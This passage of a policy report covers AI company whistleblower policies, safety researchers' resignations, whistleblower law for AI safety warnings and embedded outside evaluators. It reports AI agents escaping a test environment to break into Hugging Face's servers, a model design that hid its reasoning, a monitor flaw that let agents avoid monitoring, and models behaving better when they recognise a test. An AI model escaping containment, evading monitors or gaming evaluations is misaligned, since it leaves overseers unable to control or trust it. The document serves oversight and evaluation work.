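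The distinction is less useful when the secret itself is the danger. The technique in OpenAI's Astra model that reportedly made its reasoning harder to read was both valuable to competitors and a safety concern. An employee worried about such a design would do better to tell a regulator or expert body that can keep the details confidential, as the second principle proposes. The case for going public is much stronger if no such body exists or it does nothing.

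### What companies promise people who report concerns

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains the most recent independent comparison of internal reporting policies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. The table shows the criteria most relevant to a safety researcher. SpaceXAI appears in the index as xAI.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | SpaceXAI |
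|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy is easy to find and read | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Covers former staff, contractors and others | 9 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Independent person or team receives reports | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Anonymous reporting, with replies | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate channel for complaints about executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Appeal to the board or an independent body | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
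| Secrecy and non-disparagement terms cannot block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Covers reports that the company misled evaluators or suppressed safety results | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Average for the whole policy | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The top three companies have almost equal averages, but their policies would suit different people. An employee who fears being identified has the best protection at Anthropic, while one with a complaint about the chief executive is better off at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which have a separate channel for it. The average weights five groups of points equally, and anonymous reporting is one of eight points in its group, so raising its score from 0 to 10 would add only 10 ÷ 8 ÷ 5 = 0.25 to a company's average.

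OpenAI's score of 2 for reports of misled evaluators or suppressed results is a concern because its employees help outside evaluators such as METR. Of the five companies, only Google DeepMind gives staff even a partial right to ask the board or an independent body to review a report that an investigator has dismissed. None of the five promises to keep checking for retaliation for a year after an investigation ends.

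Who reads the reports also matters. Meta told the institute that it was developing a procedure for AI risks, under which reports would ultimately go to its internal governance function, its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk. A researcher's complaint might be about one of those people. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, reports at OpenAI used to go through the legal team, which also defends the company. OpenAI updated its policy in January 2026, but still scored only 3 for having an independent recipient.

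The Future of Life Institute gave a zero whenever it found no information, so a company may have a protection that it has not described. Google DeepMind and Meta supplied some of the evidence in survey answers, and their employees may not have the same details in writing. Meta averaged 2.2 in Future of Life Institute (2025), but it had not answered that year's survey, so part of its rise to 4.7 may come from better information. Anthropic's improvement is easier to confirm because it has since published its policy.

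A company's practices can also be worse than its policies. The 2026 index describes Meta's written policies as reasonable but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement. The Information reports that an unnamed company sent a cease-and-desist letter to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin group that had asked AI companies to publish their policies.

### Resigning to speak

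Employees who do not trust the internal channels can resign and speak publicly. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, did so in September 2026. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He thought OpenAI's staff did not fully grasp the stakes, while Anthropic's understood the risks but felt they had to win the race.

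Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). That makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing for Anthropic, though he still had equity in OpenAI. His post drew more than 115 million views.

Fortune (2026) criticised Coxon for providing no emails, screenshots or specific examples. A confidentiality clause could explain why his warning was vague, because a former employee can safely give an opinion but not the document behind it. However, someone with no specific evidence would write the same way. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but worried that it would under pressure. His resignation is therefore better evidence of what some insiders fear than of any misconduct at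 Anthropic.

Some colleagues who stayed at Anthropic replied. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, agreed that people at the company believe AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were more concerned.

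David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing models and then fixing problems guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures are growing as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup stop one mistake from causing a disaster.

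OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The essay came out two days after news that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, but TechCrunch reported no connection between the two, according to *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

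### Whether safety researchers should leave

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio argues that safety work inside these companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of shipping the next model. He rejects the claim that each company has to win because its competitors would be less responsible. He also describes how he once avoided thinking about the harm his own research might do, and suggests that others may be making the same mistake.

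Bengio offers an alternative employer, his non-profit LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million, so he has an interest in recruiting these researchers. But the offer also addresses a practical objection, that many safety researchers have few other places to do technical work on this scale.

He concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Lawfare argued similarly that people who left OpenAI in 2024 believing AI could be deadly were giving up perhaps their best opportunity to make it safer. Companies might also replace those who leave with people who worry less. If 8 members of a 20-person team would oppose a risky launch and 5 of them resign without being replaced, the share of opponents falls from 40 to 20 percent. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling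 with our lives* points out that even if a whole company stopped, it would leave the frontier to whoever was least worried.

Hubinger and Marks show that some employees can speak bluntly without leaving. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Fortune (2026). A company would find it hard to punish so many people, and the signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, so the letter is a poor test of whether a junior employee could safely criticise a decision that leadership supports.

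Whether a researcher should stay or leave probably depends on the job. Someone who can delay a launch, or who is the only person checking a particular risk, gives up a lot of influence by leaving. The case for leaving is stronger for someone whose warnings managers ignore, whose work mainly makes the next model easier to sell, or who could do similar research elsewhere. Anyone who stays to have influence could write down what they expect to change within six months, and reconsider if it doesn't. Otherwise they can easily keep finding reasons to stay, especially while their equity is still vesting.

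### Checklist for an employment or exit agreement

These questions are best put to an employment lawyer before signing, because what a company can enforce varies from place to place.

- What does the company give in return for the signature? If it is only equity that has already vested, what happens to that equity without a signature?
- Which other documents apply? Ask for the equity plan and the holding company's rules, since OpenAI's power to take back equity was partly in papers that employees may never have read.
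- Can the company cancel vested equity, buy it back cheaply or exclude the holder from share sales? Who decides whether a former employee has broken the terms?
- Does "confidential information" mean trade secrets or everything non-public? Are there written exceptions for regulators, lawyers, the board and outside evaluators?
- Does any ban on criticism cover true statements and safety concerns, when does it end, and does it bind the company as well?
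- Would a retaliation claim have to go to arbitration? If so, who chooses and pays the arbitrator, and can the employee publish the result?
- May the employee show the agreement to a lawyer, a regulator, family members and a future employer, and say publicly that it exists?
- Which legal claims does the employee give up, and do they include a reward for reporting to a regulator?
- Who receives an internal safety report, can the sender remain anonymous, and who hears an appeal? Can the company change these rules on its own?
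- How long does the employee have to decide? If the deadline is too short for legal advice, ask in writing for an extension and keep the reply.

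## Writing whistleblower law that covers AI safety warnings

Companies can rewrite their contracts and reporting policies, so employees who want to warn about a danger also need legal protection. Most US whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking, but many AI dangers don't involve breaking the law. For example, an engineer who warns that a model may soon escape its test environment may not be reporting an offence, because no federal law sets a standard for containing a model.

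Congress has protected whistleblowers one sector at a time, including nuclear workers in 1978 and federal employees in 1989, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. The law for federal employees covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if nobody has broken a rule. But Sayidali and colleagues point out that protections for private employees mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. In finance, Congress acted only after Enron's collapse and the 2008 crisis. Several members of Congress now want to protect AI workers before a comparable disaster.

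### What a drafter has to decide

The table compares two laws and a bill on the main questions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's Whistleblower Directive dates from 2019 and has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, since 2 August 2026. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, is a bill in the US Senate.

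| Choice | SB 53 | EU Directive | S. 1792 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Employees responsible for the most serious safety risks | Staff, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Actual or likely breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act | Breaches of federal law related to AI, failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger", and weak security against theft |
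| Who may receive the report | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with authority to investigate | Company channels and regulators, and in some cases the public | Managers, regulators, law enforcement and members of Congress |
| Burden of proof | Contributing-factor test | The employer must prove it had a different, justified reason | Contributing-factor test |
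| Remedies | Damages, legal fees and early court orders | Full compensation and interim relief, under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |
| Rewards | None | None required | None |
| Anonymity | Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel | Each country decides whether to accept anonymous reports | No provision |
| Contract terms | Bans terms that prevent protected reports, with no rule on arbitration | Employees cannot sign away their rights or be forced into arbitration first | Same as the EU Directive |

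How a law can reward whistleblowers depends on which warnings it covers. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. A danger that breaks no law produces no penalty, so there would be no money to share. A legislature could pay rewards from a public fund instead, but an official would then have to put a value on a disaster that never happened.

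Protecting whistleblowers also achieves little if the recipient of their report cannot act on it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. SB 53 could therefore protect an employee who reports a risk without the report leading to any action.

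### An engineer's warning under current law

Suppose an engineer on the security team of a private AI company in San Francisco finds a flaw in the environment where the company tests a new model. The model could use the flaw to reach the internet, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face's servers. The flaw has caused no harm yet. She tells her manager, who decides to wait until after the launch to fix it. She then writes to a government agency, and the company fires her.

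The Sarbanes-Oxley Act would not protect an employee who reported a safety problem at a private AI company. It might protect one at a publicly traded company such as Google or Meta, but only if the report concerned securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. A report that the company's test environments were insecure might qualify if the company had told investors they were secure.

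Another federal law protects employees of federal contractors. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a precedent for covering people who work for outside organisations. The law could also help the engineer directly if her employer has a federal contract, because it covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". But the company could argue that the danger has to be connected to the contract, and a test of an unreleased model might not be.

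#### California

California's general whistleblower law covers every employee in the state, but only for reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 also protects reports of dangers even when no law has been broken, if they come from a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer probably qualifies, since such incidents include some thefts of a model's weights. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the definition could cover a substantial share of a company's staff or only part of its safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

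She would also need reasonable cause to believe that the danger results from a "catastrophic risk". A model evading its developer's control can qualify, but only if there is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a single incident would contribute to the death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. An escape that threatened hundreds of people across separate, smaller incidents would not qualify.

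The threshold is hard to apply to an unlikely disaster. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model escapes and causes 10,000 serious injuries. The expected number of injuries is 10, well below the threshold, but the possible number is far above it. The law refers to a risk of harm on that scale, which suggests that the possible number matters. But it does not specify how likely the harm has to be for the risk to be "material", and few employees would want to risk their jobs on how a court would decide.

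An employee may find it easier to report that the company broke SB 53 than to report a catastrophic risk. The law requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company manages risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the company promised in its framework to check its test environment before every run and then skipped a check, an employee who reports this is reporting lawbreaking and doesn't have to show that the risk met the catastrophic threshold. Any employee could make this report under the general whistleblower law, whether or not she works on safety.

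But this protection depends on what the company promised. If its framework is vague or commits it to little, employees have less to report. It can also be hard for outsiders to tell which companies are covered, because SB 53 applies only to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. In January 2026, the Institute could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list is probably out of date.

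If SB 53 protects her, she can ask a court to order the company to keep her on while the case continues. The court has to consider whether her dismissal would frighten her colleagues into silence, and the order stays in force during an appeal. Such an order could be more useful than damages several years later. California's penalty for retaliation is much weaker, at no more than $10,000 per violation, compared with a maximum of $1 million for breaches of SB 53's transparency rules.

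There are no official figures yet on how often employees have used SB 53. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must produce yearly reports with anonymised totals. The law exempts the employees' own reports from public records requests.

Companies may not have fully carried out SB 53, which requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to the person who made a report. The Future of Life Institute's index, based on evidence up to June 2026, gave four of the five frontier developers a zero for anonymous reporting with replies. Those companies may have had channels that they did not describe publicly, or the law may not have covered all of them. OpenAI's zero is the hardest to explain this way, since the Institute for Law & AI had already identified it as a large frontier developer.

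#### New York

The engineer would be better protected if she worked in New York. That state's general law covers employees and individual contractors who reasonably believe that a company's practice poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The Institute for Law & AI notes that these protections cover significant harm to even one person, so she would not have to show that more than 50 people were at risk.

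An employee in New York generally has to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent and serious danger. The engineer has already told her manager. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has no whistleblower section, but employees will be able to report breaches of it under the general whistleblower statute, which covers breaches of law.

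#### The European Union

If the engineer worked in Paris, her protection would depend on whether ignoring the flaw could breach EU law. She could reasonably argue that it could, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. She could report the flaw before a breach occurred, since the Directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen.

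If the company then dismissed her, it would have to prove a justified reason unrelated to her report. She could also go to the press in some cases, for example if the public was in imminent danger or regulators had failed to take appropriate action in time. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for AI whistleblowers in November 2025, before the protections applied. An engineer in San Francisco could use the channel, but she would probably struggle to challenge a dismissal in California under European employment law.

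### The proposals in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced S. 1792 in May 2025. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill would give employees nationwide a way to report dangers even when no law has been broken, and it would not impose the 50-person threshold.

This protection is less certain because the bill covers "any failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, rather than the danger itself. When the engineer first tells her manager about the flaw, nobody has yet failed to respond, so if the company fired her that afternoon, it could argue that she had not reported a violation. She has a better case once her manager has postponed the repair, but the company could still argue that a repair after launch is an appropriate response.

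Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase because, they say, it has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and would take years of court cases to define. The phrase may serve a sensible purpose by giving companies a chance to fix a problem before an employee reports it to the government. But New York's rule does this more fairly, because the employee has to tell the company first and does not have to judge whether its answer was adequate.

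The engineer might also be able to rely on another part of S. 1792, which protects reports of security failures that could let someone acquire a state-of-the-art AI system "by theft or other means". If the escaped model could copy its own weights to an outside server, where someone else might obtain them, she could report that weakness without proving any failure to respond.

An employee would have to complain to the Department of Labor first, and could go to court if the department had not made a final decision within 180 days. The bill sets a limit of up to six years for court actions, but for the complaint to the department it adopts the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law with a 90-day deadline. An employee who saw only the six-year limit could miss the deadline for the initial complaint. Congress could prevent this by writing a longer complaint deadline into the bill.

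#### The defence bill amendment

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. But Senate Democrats blocked the bill in July over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026).

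The House passed its version on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the House version and the one the committee approved in June. The committee's announcement does not mention AI whistleblowers. Anyone relying on the amendment needs to check whether the negotiated text includes it and whether the wording has changed.

#### Other bills

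The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, also contains whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues welcome it, but with more reservations than they have about Grassley's bill. In July, House members introduced a separate bill that drew on the draft and proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Audits might find the flaw the engineer noticed, but they would not stop the company from dismissing her.

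Representatives Jan Schakowsky, Lori Trahan and Tom Kean introduced the FTC Whistleblower Act on 9 October 2026. It would protect current and former employees who report breaches of consumer protection or antitrust law to the Federal Trade Commission, and create incentives for them to come forward, according to Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). An engineer at an AI company might benefit if the company had advertised its testing as secure. If the company had made no claims about its testing, it would be harder to accuse of deception.

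The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft in early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An engineer with a safety concern could then tell an official on site, but she would still need protection from retaliation by her employer.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Would it protect the engineer? |
|---|---|---|
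| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | In force | Only at a publicly traded company, and only for reports such as fraud |
| Federal contractor law | In force | Possibly, if her employer has a federal contract |
| California's general law | In force | Only if she reasonably believes the company is breaking the law |
| SB 53 | In force | Yes, if she is a covered employee and the risk is catastrophic, or if the company broke SB 53 |
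| New York's general law | In force | Probably, if she works in New York |
| EU Directive | In force for AI Act breaches | Probably, if she works in the EU |
| S. 1792 | Introduced, not passed | Probably, once the company has failed to respond |
| Defence bill amendment | Offered in June 2026 | As under S. 1792, if it becomes law unchanged |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | Depends on the final wording |
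| FTC Whistleblower Act | Introduced, not passed | Only if she reports a breach of consumer protection or antitrust law |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Depends on the final wording |

Under current law, the protection of an employee who warns about AI safety depends heavily on where she works and what the company has promised. S. 1792 would make location matter much less, which is probably its biggest practical benefit.

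### Gaps that critics want to close

S. 1792 offers double back pay, but this may be less generous than it sounds. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. An engineer who was out of work for a year would lose all $557,000. If a court counted only salary as back pay, doubling it would give her

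2 × $278,500 = $557,000

which covers her loss and no more. If back pay included equity, she would receive $1,114,000. The bill also allows compensatory damages, which might include lost shares, but courts often treat the value of shares that have not yet vested as speculative. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention equity explicitly.

Many AI researchers in the United States hold visas that depend on their employer, so they can also lose the right to stay if they are dismissed. Gitau and colleagues propose work permits and protection from removal for up to two years, renewable while a complaint is pending. The protection would begin when the government found a credible case, because a court victory years later would not help someone who had already had to leave.

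They also object that S. 1792 cancels restrictive contract terms only after an employee has made a protected report. An employee who reads a broad confidentiality clause may never report. The SEC's rule against impeding whistleblowers prohibits the restriction itself, even if nobody has tried to report. SB 53 takes a similar approach for covered employees.

S. 1792 might also leave some reports of state-law violations unprotected. The bill covers breaches of federal law, so an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to rely on California's protections unless she could also show a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to breaches of state AI laws. They would also protect employees who help a colleague make a report or refuse an order that they reasonably believe is illegal.

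To deter large companies, they suggest fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue per violation. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum would be $5 million, or 500 times California's maximum penalty for retaliation. They also want prison sentences for managers who knowingly retaliate. Fines seem the better starting point, because a manager who feared prosecution might avoid disciplining even serious misconduct by anyone who had ever complained.

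### Leaks, trade secrets and weak claims

Whistleblower protections could expose trade secrets, since a useful warning may have to explain how a model or its security works. S. 1792 would let an employee send that explanation to any member of Congress, and some offices are poorly equipped to protect it. A bill could reduce this risk by naming an agency with secure systems and technical staff, and by setting out how employees can reach it. Employees would still need another place to report if the agency ignored them or was too close to the company.

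California's SB 53 offers a partial model. State officials may pass employees' reports to other parts of government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The state can therefore investigate a secret design without publishing it.

Trade secret law has the same gap as whistleblower law. Since 2016, a federal statute has protected people who confidentially give a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who described a secret but legal design might not qualify. S. 1792 would protect her from punishment by her employer for "any lawful act", but it has no separate immunity for trade secrets, so the company might argue that her disclosure was unlawful. A drafter could extend the 2016 immunity to confidential reports of danger.

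Going to the press is harder to reconcile with secrecy. No general US law gives private employees the right to do so, and Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that such a right would be unprecedented. They would allow it if official channels had failed, would clearly be futile or were likely to lead to retaliation, or if the danger was imminent and serious. Employees still could not disclose classified information. These conditions are close to the EU's, but they leave a lot to the employee's judgment, and she might reveal a security flaw before anyone could fix it. A public warning should therefore at least leave out technical details that the public does not need.

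Employers also worry that an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could report a minor risk to look like a whistleblower. Under the contributing-factor test, a company with good records can defend itself against such a claim. SB 53 expressly allows a company to discipline an employee for unrelated conduct even while a temporary court order protects her.

The concern is stronger for Gitau and colleagues' recommendation that Congress copy California's 90-day presumption of retaliation. A safety researcher who made a protected report every three months would be covered almost all the time. Limiting the presumption to the first report of each separate danger would avoid much of this problem.

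Legislators could discourage false reports without raising the standard for honest ones. The EU Directive requires countries to penalise people who knowingly report false information, but protects those who had reasonable grounds and turned out to be wrong. SB 53 is less consistent because it lets employees use the anonymous channel in good faith but requires "reasonable cause" for protection from retaliation. An employee who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause may therefore have no protection if the company identifies her and fires her.

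### People outside the company

These laws mainly protect people from their own employers, so they seldom help independent researchers. Earlier versions of SB 53 covered contractors, but legislators removed that coverage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. S. 1792 would protect contractors nationally, but it still defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work, which leaves out most staff of outside evaluators.

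If the engineer worked for an unpaid evaluator such as METR and found the same flaw while testing the developer's model, the developer could not dismiss her, but it could end METR's access or ask METR to take her off the project. S. 1792 would probably not prohibit either. It might protect her if METR punished her for the report, but the developer would have a stronger motive to silence her.

Narrow definitions have left whistleblowers unprotected before. Two senators who wrote the Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower provision complained that the Department of Labor's narrow reading had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court held in 2014 that it also covered employees of a public company's contractors.

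Gitau and colleagues would prevent a similar problem by covering anyone given access to a developer's non-public system under a written agreement with the developer. They would also cover organisations, so that METR could bring a claim. A court would then need to distinguish retaliation from an ordinary decision to end an evaluation, because the developer could say the project had finished or that it preferred another evaluator. That explanation would be easier to check if the agreement set a fixed period of access and a short list of reasons for ending it early.

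Even this change would leave out a university researcher who tests a public model through a paid account. She doesn't work for the developer and has no agreement giving her access to a non-public system. If the company closes her account after an unwelcome finding, a safe harbour would help her more than any of these whistleblower laws.

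## Setting terms for outside evaluators who work inside a company

Whistleblower law gives outside evaluators little protection, so their independence depends mostly on the agreement they sign with the developer. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but evaluators have usually done such testing remotely and shortly before release. Embedded evaluators work in the developer's offices instead.

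### Why evaluators want to be inside

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model misses a lot. A model can do damage while the company uses it internally, long before release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during internal testing, so a test of the released product would have come too late. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than usual.

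A company can share some of this evidence remotely. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning traces. A working monitoring system is much harder to share. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that watches its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so the agent was much less likely to be monitored. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. To let a remote tester find it, Anthropic would have had to copy its infrastructure and keep the copy up to date.

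Evaluators who work on site still need enough time and access. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Companies also take on risks, since an embedded evaluator may overhear secrets unrelated to the assessment and later join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, separate rooms, activity logs and a waiting period before an evaluator can work for a rival. They argue that strict enough rules could make an evaluator less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

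### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who could check whether it followed its stated safety practices. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

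"Employee-like" access is a loose standard, because companies also restrict what their own employees can see. Charnock and colleagues define it as the access given to an employee who does similar risk assessments, or to a senior alignment researcher. They recommend that the company grant any other request from evaluators unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it explain any refusal.

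OpenAI published more detailed principles on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted outsiders to examine its safety cases, including whether staff had followed the conditions in them and whether training rewarded deception. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave the evaluators' findings little weight.

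### METR's assessment of Anthropic

*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR employee-level access for safety reviews in mid-October. METR was already working there to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. That assessment had started on 12 August, a month before the pledges.

METR spent eleven weeks estimating how fast Anthropic is improving its models, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR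 got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was a composite benchmark score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

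According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

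Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Anyone worried about a race between developers would not want that either. To Anthropic's credit, METR could also freely publish its main conclusions about risk, which were not flattering. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals, and an outsider cannot tell how many safety alone would have justified.

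The public still learned something from METR's inside access that it could not have learned otherwise. In August Anthropic had published a risk report in which it said AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version, in which the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

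### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project to find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. Apollo will look for such attempts in training, testing and internal use, and examine whether anyone could detect them from a model's reasoning.

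METR's first assessment will cover OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, has a different role. It will help monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may be valuable, but it is closer to consultancy than to independent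 assessment.

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 12 August to 29 October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Staff | Equivalent of two and a half full-time people | Six | Number not announced |
| Access | Internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models, interviews | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, approved employees | A handful of models, raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, transcripts, safety cases |
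| Who approves the evaluator's staff | – | – | OpenAI |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | – | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction right | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Internal-only models | METR saw data about them but did not test them | Access to selected unreleased models | Access to at least one, but no publication of results |
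| Appeals | – | OpenAI's dispute procedure | OpenAI executives, then a board committee, or the committee directly |
| Who sees the full report | Anthropic, before publication | OpenAI, before publication | OpenAI and the board committee |

(Dashes mark details left out of this comparison.)

### Transluce's terms in practice

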